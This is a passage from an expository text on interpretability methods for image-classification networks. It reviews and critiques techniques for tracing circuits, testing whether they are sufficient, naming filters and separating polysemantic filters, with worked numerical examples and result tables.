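*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that setting a component's output to zero can push a model far from its normal operating conditions and cause effects unrelated to the component's role. Replacing the output with its average over a set of reference inputs partly avoids this, but an average can be just as unusual. For example, if the activations of two filters trace a circle as the input varies, their average is at the centre, where no real input would put them.

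The choice of replacement value can reverse a result. Suppose P and Q each have an activation of 1 in half of the reference pictures and 0 in the rest, so both average 0.5. Replacing both with zero lowers min(1, P + Q) from 1 to 0. Replacing both with their averages leaves it at min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so the researcher would conclude that P and Q don't matter, even together.

There is a reasonable case for replacing a filter's output with zero in ReLU networks. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* argues that a positive activation marks the presence of a feature and zero marks its absence, so zero is a more natural replacement for a filter's output than a black pixel is for part of a picture. Any one filter often outputs zero at a given position, but a test of sufficiency sets hundreds of filters to zero at every position, which is much less typical of the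 network.

Hadad and colleagues compared the two replacements by searching for circuits with each one. They used verification software to check whether each circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every set of activations the removed filters could take over a continuous range of inputs. The table gives the share of circuits that passed in the three networks in which the researchers worked with filters.

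| Pictures | Found with zero | Found with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% |

Neither replacement was better in every case, and only the difference for CIFAR-10 is clearly larger than the margins of error. A search that ran the verification at every step found circuits that always passed. These circuits were hardly any larger. For CIFAR-10 they had 65.6 filters on average, compared with 65.1 when the replacement value was zero and 64.1 when it was the average. The weaker circuits therefore seem to have had the wrong filters rather than too few. The verified search took about 90 minutes per circuit for CIFAR-10, while the ordinary searches took a tenth of a second or less.

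### Following a feature forward

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build chains by switching off one filter at a time. They start with one picture. A filter is a starting point if its activation on this picture is in the top 1% of its activations on all pictures. This compares each filter only with itself, so multiplying a filter's activations by a constant can't get it selected, though it can in Summit.

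To find links, they set the starting filter to zero, compute the next layer again, and record how far each filter there drops. The sensitivity score of a target filter is its share of the total drop:

score = max(0, activation before − activation after) / sum of the same quantity for all targets

If three filters drop by 6, 3 and 1 and a fourth rises by 2, their scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The fourth filter rose because the starting filter had been inhibiting it, so inhibitory links, like those between the two sets of dog-head detectors in InceptionV1, never enter the chain. Dividing by the total drop also hides the size of the effect, since drops of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same scores as drops of 6, 3 and 1.

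Kwon and colleagues remove one filter at a time because testing every combination would take too long. This is less of a problem over a single convolutional layer than the example of P and Q suggests. When a filter is firing, its output is a plain weighted sum, so removing any positive contribution must lower it. But in ResNet-50, each step of their chains crosses a whole residual block, and the ReLUs inside the block mean that one filter can make up for the loss of another.

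A link also has to pass a second test, because a large drop can connect two filters that seem to have nothing in common. Kwon and colleagues take the pictures that most excite the earlier filter and measure what fraction of them are also among the pictures that most excite the later one. If each filter has 50 such pictures and they share 20, the overlap is 0.4.

Both tests need a threshold. For the sensitivity score, Kwon and colleagues use a statistical method for extreme events to model the upper tail of the scores and pick out the exceptionally large ones. For the overlap, they use the average over all filters in the target layer. A filter that passes both tests joins the chain and becomes a new starting point, and the search continues forward until no more filters pass. Each original starting filter gets its own chain.

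The overlap test makes the chains easier to read, but it can discard links that the network uses. A wheel detector that responds best to bicycles may share few top pictures with the car detector it feeds. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a strict threshold could remove valid links between polysemantic filters. Such a threshold could remove the route from wheels to "car" through InceptionV1's dog filters.

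For a picture of a scoreboard, the method found 17 chains in ResNet-50, including one for the sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Because these chains start from a feature rather than the class score, they can show what pictures of different classes have in common, such as a wheel chain shared by tanks, minibuses and moving vans, or a radiating pattern shared by a daisy and a peacock. The search does not test whether the sky affects the score for "scoreboard", which needs a separate experiment.

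### Testing the chains

Kwon and colleagues ran that experiment on 100 random ImageNet pictures. They switched off the filters in the chains and measured the class score, then did the same with an equal number of random filters and an equal number from outside the chains. The average scores were:

| Network | Intact | Without the chains | Without random filters | Without filters outside the chains |
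|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

In ResNet-50, removing the chains lowered the score by 10.76 points, about seven times as much as removing random filters did. The scores of all four networks depended heavily on the filters in the chains, which is good evidence that these filters, taken together, are necessary for a normal score.

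The evidence for sufficiency is much weaker. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are both faithful, meaning they can do the task on their own, and complete. But they removed only as many filters from outside the chains as there were inside. A score of 16.12 shows that the network can lose that many other filters, but not that the chains would work without any others. Testing that would require switching off every filter outside the chains, as in the protein study.

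The comparison with random filters is also a rather weak test. The search starts from filters that respond very strongly to the picture, while many random filters would have barely responded to it, so switching them off would change little. Switching off equally active filters from outside the chains would have been a better control, closer to the one that Rajaram and colleagues used on CatFish.

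The scores in the table don't measure individual links, because the test switches off all the filters in a chain at once. To test the links, Kwon and colleagues removed connections in the last block of ResNet-50 in order of sensitivity, and separately added them in the same order. Performance fell as they removed the strongest links and improved as they added them. The gradient-based ranking of Rajaram and colleagues gave slightly steeper curves, so the extra computation for real ablations didn't produce a better ordering of the links. Kwon and colleagues respond that their method separates the concepts in a picture, while the gradient method produces a single chain for all of them. In a small user study, most participants also found the connections appropriate.

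### A black dog taken for a soccer ball

Kwon and colleagues used these chains to study a mistake by ResNet-50, which had classified a picture of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. They found the picture's chains in the last residual block, then switched each one off and, separately, doubled its activations. Each time, they measured the change in the score for "schipperke".

Among the chains switched off, one whose filters respond to things typical of soccer-ball pictures raised the schipperke score most. Among those amplified, a chain related to schipperkes and black objects raised it most. So the network had detected evidence for schipperke, the right answer, but the soccer-ball filters were lowering its score.

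This test is more precise than covering the dog's ear in Cheng and colleagues' example, because the picture stayed the same and only the filters on one chain changed. However, the experiment measured the score for the correct class, and a higher schipperke score corrects the mistake only if it exceeds the "soccer ball" score. Doubling a chain's activations may also produce activity levels that no photograph would.

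### Removing everything a filter doesn't need

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez's work on pruning, which earlier served as a check on reading weights, comes much closer to a test of sufficiency. They choose a filter and look for the smallest set of weight grids in the layers below that still produces its responses. If f(x) is the filter's response to picture x in the full network and g(x) is its response in the reduced one, the aim is to minimise

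Σₓ |f(x) − g(x)|

while keeping no more than a fixed number of grids. Each grid is either kept with its original weights or set to zero. Retraining the remaining weights is not allowed, because that could create a new circuit instead of finding one that was already there.

Trying every combination is impossible, so Hamblin and colleagues score each grid separately and keep those with the highest scores. They compared three ways of scoring:

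- ActGrad multiplies what the grid adds to the later filter's map at each position by the gradient of f there, ignores the sign, and averages over positions.
- SNIP multiplies each weight in the grid by the gradient of f with respect to that weight, and again averages the absolute values.
- FORCE applies SNIP in ten rounds, removing some grids each time and scoring the rest again in the reduced network.

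Each score is a sum over 2,000 pictures. ActGrad and SNIP estimate the effect of removing one grid from an intact network, but the experiment removes thousands. If grids P and Q can each substitute for the other, both can score zero and both can be removed. FORCE addresses this by scoring again after Q is removed, which gives it a chance to keep P. In practice, the three measures worked about equally well, with ActGrad slightly better in some cases. Either such substitutes were rare for these filters, or ten rounds of estimates weren't enough to find them.

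For the largest test, Hamblin and colleagues used a version of AlexNet that they had trained further to push unneeded weights towards zero. The extra training lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 56.55% to 53.03%. They then made a separate circuit for each of the 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers. When they removed half of the relevant grids, every filter's responses still correlated with the originals at above 0.99.

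The results varied much more with fewer grids. Of the circuits that kept 1% of the grids, 5.7% had no unbroken route from the picture to the chosen filter. That share rose to 29.8% at 0.5% of the grids and 80.7% at 0.1%. The 13-grid AlexNet circuit mentioned earlier is therefore exceptional. Its strongest links seem to detect a magenta dot to the right of centre, which is much simpler than the picture generated for the filter in the full network suggests.

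A circuit that responded half as strongly as the original filter to every picture would correlate perfectly with it, but the layers above would receive half the usual signal. Hamblin and colleagues reason that one can easily recover the original responses from the circuit's. A researcher with both sets of numbers can do this, but the rest of the network makes no such correction. The experiment also ends at the chosen filter, so it can't show whether the circuit would preserve a class score.

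### Different circuits for different pictures

The scores depend on the pictures, so the same method can find the part of a circuit that handles one kind of picture. Hamblin and colleagues tried this on a polysemantic filter in the last convolutional layer of the retrained AlexNet. The filter fires for terriers' faces and for metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They made one circuit using the terrier pictures and another using the cylinder pictures.

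Each circuit preserved the filter's response to its own pictures after the response to the others had broken down. In the first layer, where filters detect simple patterns, the two circuits shared most of their grids, but they diverged in later layers. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues mixed the pictures of terriers and cylinders and split them into two random groups. The circuits made from these groups were nearly the same and worked equally well for both. This is good evidence that the filter combines two separate computations rather than responding to some hidden similarity between terriers and cylinders.

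A filter that appears to detect only one thing can also have several circuits. Hamblin and colleagues tested another AlexNet filter, which responds to concentric circles, with quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and orientations. The circuit they made from the response to one arc still responded to larger and smaller arcs with the same orientation, but no longer to arcs with other orientations. A circuit made from an arc with a different orientation shared less than a tenth of its grids with the first.

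Right-angled corners inhibited the filter, and circuits made from corners kept that inhibition. Part of the circuit detects circles by inhibiting the filter in response to other shapes, as in InceptionV1's circle detector. A method that keeps only positive links, like the sensitivity score, would lose this part.

### A circuit the intact network didn't use

A circuit that passes a strict test of sufficiency may still not be the one that produced the original answer. For example, if the output is min(1, P + Q), P alone is sufficient, but Q was also on in the intact network. A more serious problem is a circuit that works only because the researcher removed the rest of the network.

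Suppose filters F and G have activations of 3 and 4. The next layer has three identical filters, H₁, H₂ and H₃, each equal to ReLU(F/3), and a fourth filter, E = ReLU(F − G). The class score is H₁ + H₂ + H₃ + E.

| Filters left on | H₁ + H₂ + H₃ | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| F, H₁, H₂, H₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| F, E | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest circuit that keeps the score at 3 consists of F and E. But E was inactive in the intact network because G inhibited it, and removing G activated it. A diagram of F leading to E would therefore misrepresent the original decision, although it would describe the reduced network accurately.

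Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues make this argument in the 2021 work on critical pathways. Their main target is distillation-guided routing, a method from *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018). It puts an adjustable gate on each filter's output, then learns the settings for one picture by minimising

change in the output + γ × sum of the gates

The gates can't be negative, and a larger γ closes more of them. The filters whose gates stay open form the chain. The method can close about 87% of the gates in VGG-16 while leaving the prediction intact.

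To show what can go wrong, Khakzar and colleagues designed a procedure to look for misleading circuits. It ranks the units in VGG-16 by the absolute value of activation times gradient, removes the lowest-ranked, and repeats. Units that are inactive at a given step are exempt from removal, so they can become active later as others are removed. When they ran this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and kept 10% of the units, about 69% of the kept units had been inactive in the intact network.

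Because the procedure favours silent units by design, the 69% shows only that such circuits exist and can preserve the response. Distillation-guided routing is a fairer test. When every gate started fully open, as in the original work, about 8% of the selected units had been silent. Random starting settings led to selections further from the originally active units. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that the original researchers found meaningful chains because they happened to start with the gates open, a choice the original work didn't discuss.

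These percentages probably understate the difference between the selected circuit and the one the network used. Silent units contributed nothing to the response, but some active ones may not have mattered either, or may have had a different effect before the other units were switched off.

Removing parts of the picture raises a similar problem. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) starts from the idea that a network learns many rules for the same input, any one of which may be enough for the prediction. The method finds a small set of pixels that preserves the prediction and reads a chain from the filters that respond to them. When only about 5% of the pixels were kept in a picture of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, ResNet-18's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. Those pixels are sufficient for the prediction, but the rise shows that the network was doing something different with the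 full picture. The chain explains how the network recognises the dog from those pixels, which may differ from how it processed them together with the background.

### Choosing by contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting units by their contribution to the original response instead. One measure they tried is the absolute value of activation times gradient, with no repeated removal. The other applies Integrated Gradients to the activations, with zero as the baseline. A unit that was silent has zero activation, so both measures give it zero contribution, and E could never be selected ahead of the H filters.

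Activation times gradient gives both P and Q zero, for the same reason as before. Integrated Gradients raises P and Q together, and the score increases until each reaches 0.5, then stays at 1. The average gradient is 0.5, so each filter gets a contribution of 0.5. The contributions in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with the whole layer set to zero, so Khakzar and colleagues could rank units from different layers in one list.

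The selected units were checked by generating pictures. For a photograph of figs, VGG-16 was restricted to 2% of its units, and a new picture was adjusted until the response was as strong as possible. Figs appeared when the units were selected by contribution. When the units were selected for preserving the output, the picture looked like noise unless the method was distillation-guided routing with open gates. For a photograph of a bird, the top unit chosen by contribution in the last convolutional layer responded to a bird's eye, and the one chosen by routing with open gates responded to feathers.

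The numerical tests are less direct. Khakzar and colleagues froze every unit outside the chain at its original activation and used the gradient through the units in the chain to mark the important pixels. They then blanked out the pixels marked most important, retrained the network on the altered pictures, and measured its accuracy. If the accuracy stays high, the pixels can't have been important. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve as more pixels are blanked out, so a lower value is better.

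| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients on units, then the chain | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Activation × gradient on units, then the chain | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Integrated Gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Selecting units first worked much better than applying the same formula directly to pixels. But Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap from a single layer and doesn't trace a chain, did about as well. Finding the right pixels is therefore some evidence that the selected units carry relevant information, but it doesn't show that they are linked correctly.

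Freezing the other units prevents silent ones from switching on, so the chain stays close to the original computation. But the frozen units still supply their original activations to the layers above, so the experiment doesn't test whether the chain can produce the score without them. Khakzar and colleagues avoid circuits like F and E by not requiring the chain to be sufficient on its own.

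## What the intermediate filters on a chain respond to

The network does not label its filters, so a person or a program has to name each filter on a chain by examining pictures associated with it and deciding what they have in common. Khakzar and colleagues, for example, relied on such pictures to report that a filter on one of their chains responded to a bird's eye. If a name is wrong, the chain can be a false account of the network's decision even when its filters and links are right.

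### Where the names come from

Researchers name most filters by looking at which pictures in a large collection activate them most strongly. To rank the pictures, they first have to reduce each activation map to one number. Achtibat and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. Summing the map's values favours pictures that show the feature in many places, while taking the highest value favours pictures with one very strong example. Suppose a picture of a brick wall produces twenty activations of 2 and a picture of a window produces one activation of 9. The wall ranks first by sum (40 against 9) and the window by maximum (9 against 2), so the filter might be named after either one.

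A program can also choose the name from a list. Network Dissection, a method from 2017, compares each filter's map with Broden, the collection of labelled pictures that Wang and colleagues used for CHAIN, and looks for a concept whose outlines match where the filter fires. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) points out that this limits the names to Broden's vocabulary. A filter that responds to something nobody outlined gets either no name or the name of something similar.

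In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, Nguyen, Hagenmayer and colleagues (2021) average each filter's activation over the pictures in each ImageNet class, then tag the most active filters in each layer with that class's name. One filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander", which suggests that it detects a black and yellow pattern. Another received "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade", which all have a trapezoid shape.

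Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 100 filters by hand and found that the tags fitted together for 88% of them. That figure is hard to judge without a comparison, because people can find something in common between many sets of three objects. In a second test, the program listed the tags on the filters that a new picture activated most and checked whether the picture's class was among the 50 most frequent tags. It was for about 80% of the pictures, compared with 5% for a random list of 50 classes. But to get this result, each class had to tag a quarter of the filters in a layer, so the average filter had 250 of the 1,000 class names. So many tags may help to predict a picture's class, but they no longer describe what the filter responds to.

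### White strokes or written characters

Achtibat and colleagues argue that the strongest activations aren't always the most informative, because a filter can activate strongly on a picture without affecting the result. Their alternative, relevance maximisation, ranks pictures by the filter's relevance to a class score. Suppose a filter has an activation of 10 on a picture of a zebra crossing and 6 on a picture of a printed page. If its activation has no effect on the class score in the first picture, and each unit adds half a point to the score in the second, its relevance is 0 for the crossing and 3 for the page. Relevance maximisation therefore ranks the page first, even though the crossing activates the filter more strongly.

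In a similar case, a backward pass through a version of VGG-16 showed that, for a photograph of a safe, the network was using a horizontal band in the middle of the picture that contained a watermark. Achtibat and colleagues identified the filters in the tenth of the thirteen convolutional layers that were most relevant in that band. These filters seemed to detect white strokes, judging by the pictures that activated them most. The pictures in which they were most relevant showed written characters.

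The second name explains the network's behaviour better. Many ImageNet pictures of safes, whistles, mops, screws and can openers have similar watermarks, and the network had learned to use the lettering as a clue to the class. A researcher who saw only "white strokes" on the chain for "safe" would probably have taken them for part of the safe. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and found that the lettering had helped the network, but the network could still recognise the safe without those filters.

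"White strokes" is still an accurate description. Filter 361 was also relevant to pictures of pumas, where it responded to the whiskers, and to pictures of spider webs, which have nothing to do with writing but also contain thin pale lines. The pictures chosen by activation showed what the filter detects, while those chosen by relevance showed what the network mostly uses it for. A chain for one class needs to describe the filter's use, which can change with the class. Achtibat and colleagues therefore warn that deleting such a filter to stop the network from relying on watermarks could harm its recognition of pumas.

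### Why generated pictures can mislead

Pictures generated from noise were meant to avoid the coincidences of a photo collection, but they have their own faults. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) lists three common ones: repeated patterns, artificial colours or textures, and features unrelated to the filter. Maximising the activation can cause all three. If the aim is to maximise the total over the map of a filter that responds to eyes, a picture covered in eyes scores higher than a face with two. An unnatural colour may also activate a filter more strongly than anything in a photograph does, so the picture shows an extreme that the filter never reaches in normal use.

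VITAL aims for typical activations instead of the highest ones. It takes real pictures that activate the filter strongly and records their activations in a few layers. It then adjusts the generated picture until the activations in each channel have about the same distribution as in the real pictures. To compare two distributions, it sorts both lists of activations and matches the largest with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. For example, if a channel has activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 on the real pictures, a generated picture with 9, 9, 9 and 9 matches badly, even though its total is much higher. This discourages pictures that repeat one feature everywhere, such as a wall of eyes.

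Matching distributions doesn't remove irrelevant features. For example, birds often appear on grass, so a typical picture for a beak filter would include grass. VITAL deals with this by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the chosen filter. In one ResNet-50 example, a filter in an earlier block was strongly active on the background of an animal picture but had little relevance to a later filter for ears, so VITAL gave the background little weight.

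In tests that included a study with people, Görgün and colleagues found VITAL's pictures easier to understand than those from older methods, but a picture can be easy to understand without describing the filter accurately. Olah could use a generated picture to check whether a filter detected dog heads or only their fur, because the picture didn't come from photographs of dogs. VITAL's pictures are a weaker check because the method builds them to resemble real pictures that someone has already selected, so they can inherit whatever those pictures have in common.

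### What people can tell from the pictures

Several experiments have measured how well people understand a unit from pictures like these. Participants usually see the pictures that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. An early study, by Borowski and colleagues in 2021, found that natural pictures explain activations better than generated ones. In a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants chose correctly 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters across it.

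Colin and colleagues showed that these scores are too generous. They repeated the test but replaced the most activating pictures with pictures from the middle of each unit's ranking, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, presumably because the least activating pictures helped them rule out the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32's units were easier to understand than ResNet-50's, the reverse of the original ranking. Still, participants did much better with the most activating pictures than with the replacements, so the most activating pictures do give some information about the units.

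Colin and colleagues then designed two tests in which participants could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. In both, participants saw a generated picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the unit, and heatmaps of where it fired in them. In the first test, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the unit to fire. A click scored 50 on a place with average activation and 100 on the place with the strongest. In the second, they described in their own words what the unit responded to, and a program called CLIP rated how well each description fitted the photographs. Unrelated descriptions scored about 0.19. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

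| Model | Trained on | Pointing score | Fit of description | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

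The four general-purpose models at the bottom of the table were harder to understand than ViT-B, which is about the same size and was trained only on labelled images. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest pointing score. A researcher who labels filters alone could likewise feel sure of names that are wrong.

In this study, Colin and colleagues used units found with sparse autoencoders, a method Gorton had applied to the curve detectors, rather than single filters or neurons. Because these units were meant to represent one thing each and were chosen to be easy to name, the scores don't show how well people would do with the ordinary filters on a chain.

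Models whose units fired in small, well-defined areas scored higher in both tests. Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' other conclusion, that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. For one task, outlining objects, the correlation between performance and the fit of the descriptions was −0.77, which is large but not statistically significant with so few models.

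### Shared filters early, preferences later

The names given to filters tend to become more specific along a chain. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) examined the filters with the most clearly grouped responses in the last two of ResNet-50's four main stages. In the third stage, these filters tended to respond to textures and simple patterns that appear in many classes, such as fur, stripes or latticework. In the fourth, they responded to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings.

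Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this change without naming what each filter responds to. For each filter in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they calculated the average activation for every class and then the standard deviation of those ten averages. A filter that averages 2 for every class and one that averages 20 for cats and 0 for everything else have the same overall average, but their standard deviations are 0 and 6. After normalising the values and averaging them over each layer, Yu and colleagues found that the standard deviation increased from the low layers to the high ones, and that most filters in the high layers responded mainly to a single class.

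The researchers used this result to cut out a chain for each class. They kept all the filters in the first seven convolutional layers, since the classes share them. In each of the last six layers, they ranked the filters by their average activation for the class multiplied by the size of the class score's gradient, and kept the top 10%, or about 52 of 512. They also set the biases for the class scores to zero but did not retrain the network.

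The reduced network for a class only has to decide whether a picture belongs to that class. On average, it accepted 98.6% of the pictures that did and 11.0% of those that didn't. This tests whether the chain is sufficient for that decision, because everything outside it in the last six layers was removed. The result is less impressive as classification. If all ten classes are equally common, pictures from other classes outnumber those from the right class nine to one, so about half of the pictures that a reduced network accepts belong to another class. Accuracy collapsed when fewer than 10% of the filters were kept.

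The separation between classes may also depend on the small number of classes. With 512 filters per layer and ten classes, each class could have about 51 filters to itself. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a layer of 512 filters can't give each class its own filter. Yu and colleagues left testing on ImageNet for later work. The watermark filter, which contributes to the scores for safes, mops and pumas, shows that a high-layer filter in an ImageNet network can serve many classes.

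### Following concepts from layer to layer

If a filter serves several purposes, several names may describe it better than one. In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) score each filter for every concept on a list and trace how the concepts in one layer relate to those in the next. They made two labelled datasets. The first contains handwritten digits, which a three-layer network classifies as even or odd. Its 21 concepts have three levels: strokes, shapes made of strokes, and the digits themselves. The second contains photographs of ten kinds of animal, which a five-layer network classifies as carnivores or herbivores. Its 49 concepts range from colours to the animals' names.

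To find a filter's concepts, the method generates an image of the pattern the filter has learned, lays it over the input picture, and runs the network on the result. An extra component, trained along with the network, compares the network's output with each concept on the list and produces the scores. The scores therefore reflect how the network reacts to a picture altered to emphasise the filter's pattern, which is a rather indirect measure of what the filter itself detects.

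The links come from rank correlation. For two filters in neighbouring layers, the method asks whether the pictures that score high on one concept in the first filter also score high on another concept in the second. It ranks the pictures both ways and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pictures and d is the difference between a picture's two ranks. With five pictures in the same order except that the top two have changed places, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If ρ is above a threshold, Mu and colleagues draw a link from the first concept to the second. They ignore its sign, so a concept that becomes weaker whenever another becomes stronger also counts as flowing into it.

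For the digit 7, the links led from "vertical stroke" and "curve" to "cornered shape" and then to "digit 7". For seals, they led from "black" and "furry" to body parts such as a tail, then to traits and habits, and finally to "seal". The chain for seals also included "quadrupedal". Mu and colleagues suggest that a seal's posture resembles that of a four-legged animal, but the link could equally be a coincidental correlation, since the formula doesn't require the second filter to use the first.

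The links were tested by removing connections between filters. In the digit network, removing connections with concept links lowered accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, once roughly 30% of all connections were gone. Removing nearly 95% of the connections without concept links still left accuracy at about 60%, so the connections with concept links were clearly more important. But at the settings for this test, two filters counted as linked if any one of about 200 pairs of concepts passed the threshold. The method may therefore have picked out filters that vary a lot from picture to picture, whatever their concepts. Repeating the test with connections chosen by the correlation of plain activations would show whether the concepts added anything.

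The result for the animal network is weaker than it looks. Removing concept links reduced accuracy to 40%, which Mu and colleagues describe as worse than guessing and take as a sign that the network had lost essential meaning. But the two classes make up 60% and 40% of the pictures, so a network that had stopped working and gave the same answer every time would score either 60% or 40%, depending on the answer.

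### One filter, several meanings

Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A researcher tracing a clock decision might look up the pictures that activate the channel most, see several cauliflowers, and conclude either that the chain is wrong or that the network detects some resemblance between the two. If those pictures were all clocks, the label "clock" would seem correct and the researcher wouldn't learn about the cauliflowers. The researcher could also compare the chains for the two classes, find that they share this filter, and mistake it for a shared feature. The same problem occurs in InceptionV1, which spreads its car feature over filters for dogs.

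Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that when a channel has several meanings, a generated picture may show only one of them or blend them. The picture for channel 1660 contained parts of clocks and patterns from cauliflowers.

It isn't clear how common these filters are at different depths. Gupta and Kumar devised an index that is high when the 50 image patches that activate a filter most strongly fall into distinct groups, the groups match different classes, and each group has a clear name. They found higher values in ResNet-50's last stage than in the one before. But one part of the index compares the grouping with that of randomly rotated data, and rotation can't remove the grouping because it preserves the distances between points. They also give two very different figures, 0.599 and 0.987, for how well the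 index separates real filters in the last stage from random data. Because the index is higher when groups match classes, it would also tend to rise in any layer where filters respond more strongly to particular classes.

A better approach is to look at what drives the filter. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a filter with two meanings has two circuits leading into it. Hamblin and colleagues had found this for a filter that fires for terriers and metal cylinders, but they began with pictures already sorted into the two kinds, whereas PURE sorts them itself.

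One method for separating a filter's meanings starts with the 100 pictures that activate the filter most. For each picture, it calculates how much every filter in the layer below contributed, measured as activation times gradient. A standard clustering method then divides the pictures into two groups based on their lists of contributions. Each group becomes a "virtual" filter with its own pictures and name. To find out which meaning is active in a new picture, the researcher calculates its list of contributions and checks which group is closer.

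A small example shows why this works. Suppose a filter adds up the outputs of three others, which detect fur, walls and edges. A dog and a maze both activate it at 5:

| Picture | From fur | From walls | From edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maze | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The totals are the same, but they come from mostly different contributions. Dreyer and colleagues found one filter that responds this way to shaggy dogs and mazes, and another that responds this way to lipstick and wild boar.

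Clustering the activations of the whole layer is simpler, but those activations reflect everything in the picture. One filter in ResNet-101 responded to vegetation on the horizon. Two pictures of such a horizon had very different activations if one also contained an aeroplane and the other a boat. Contributions leave out objects like these, which are irrelevant to the filter. Across the networks that Dreyer and colleagues tested, the pictures within each of PURE's groups were more alike, and the groups differed more from each other, than when pictures were grouped by activations.

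Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, not people, to judge the likeness, so it is uncertain how much easier the new filters are to name. The clustering also returns two groups whether or not a filter has two meanings. PURE splits even the filters they show that respond only to lines or only to a coral-like texture, so a researcher has to check how far apart the groups are before giving them different names. Although PURE refers to circuits, it examines only the layer below, so it can't show whether a filter there is itself a mixture.

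### Splitting a filter without changing the network

PURE sorts the pictures without changing the network. Two later methods put the separate filters into the network, so a researcher can run them, generate pictures for them, or switch one off.

Hesse and colleagues begin with channels that matter to at least two classes. They count a channel as mattering to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the class score in at least three quarters of the pictures. They then compare the average contributions from the layer below for the two classes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. If the similarity is below 0.5, they treat the channel as having two meanings. The dog and the maze in the example have a similarity of 0.06. Clocks and cauliflowers, the featured example, have a similarity of 0.47, just under the threshold.

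The method replaces the channel with three copies. The first loses the inputs that matter mainly for the second class, and the second loses those that matter mainly for the first. Inputs that matter to both are now present twice, so the third copy contains only those, and the network subtracts it. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid the subtraction by dividing each shared weight equally between the new filters. In the example, edges are the shared input:

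| New filter | Dog | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse: fur + edges | 5 | 1 |
| Hesse: walls + edges | 1 | 5 |
| Hesse: edges, subtracted | 1 | 1 |
| DUNE: fur + half of edges | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| DUNE: walls + half of edges | 0.5 | 4.5 |

Both sets add up to 5 for each picture. In ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues used new pictures to test all the channels that met their definition. The filter for the first class responded at 114% of the original channel's activation to pictures of that class and at −9% to pictures of the other. The filter for the second class responded at 125% to pictures of its own class and at −21% to pictures of the first. The third copy's response was close to zero. The split wasn't perfect, since the picture generated for the clock filter still showed faint traces of cauliflower.

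The method needs class labels and handles two meanings at a time. DUNE, which works without labels, clusters the contributions behind a unit's strongest activations, much as PURE does, but determines the number of groups from the data. Bağcı and colleagues tested it mainly on DINOv2 and compared it with sparse autoencoders, which usually lose some of a layer's information. The coherence score in the table measures how alike a unit's top pictures are, and the prediction score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all pictures.

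| Units | Accuracy on ImageNet | Coherence | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| DUNE | 84.3% | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 82.9% | 56.9 | 31.8 |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 81.3% | 51.6 | 33.0 |
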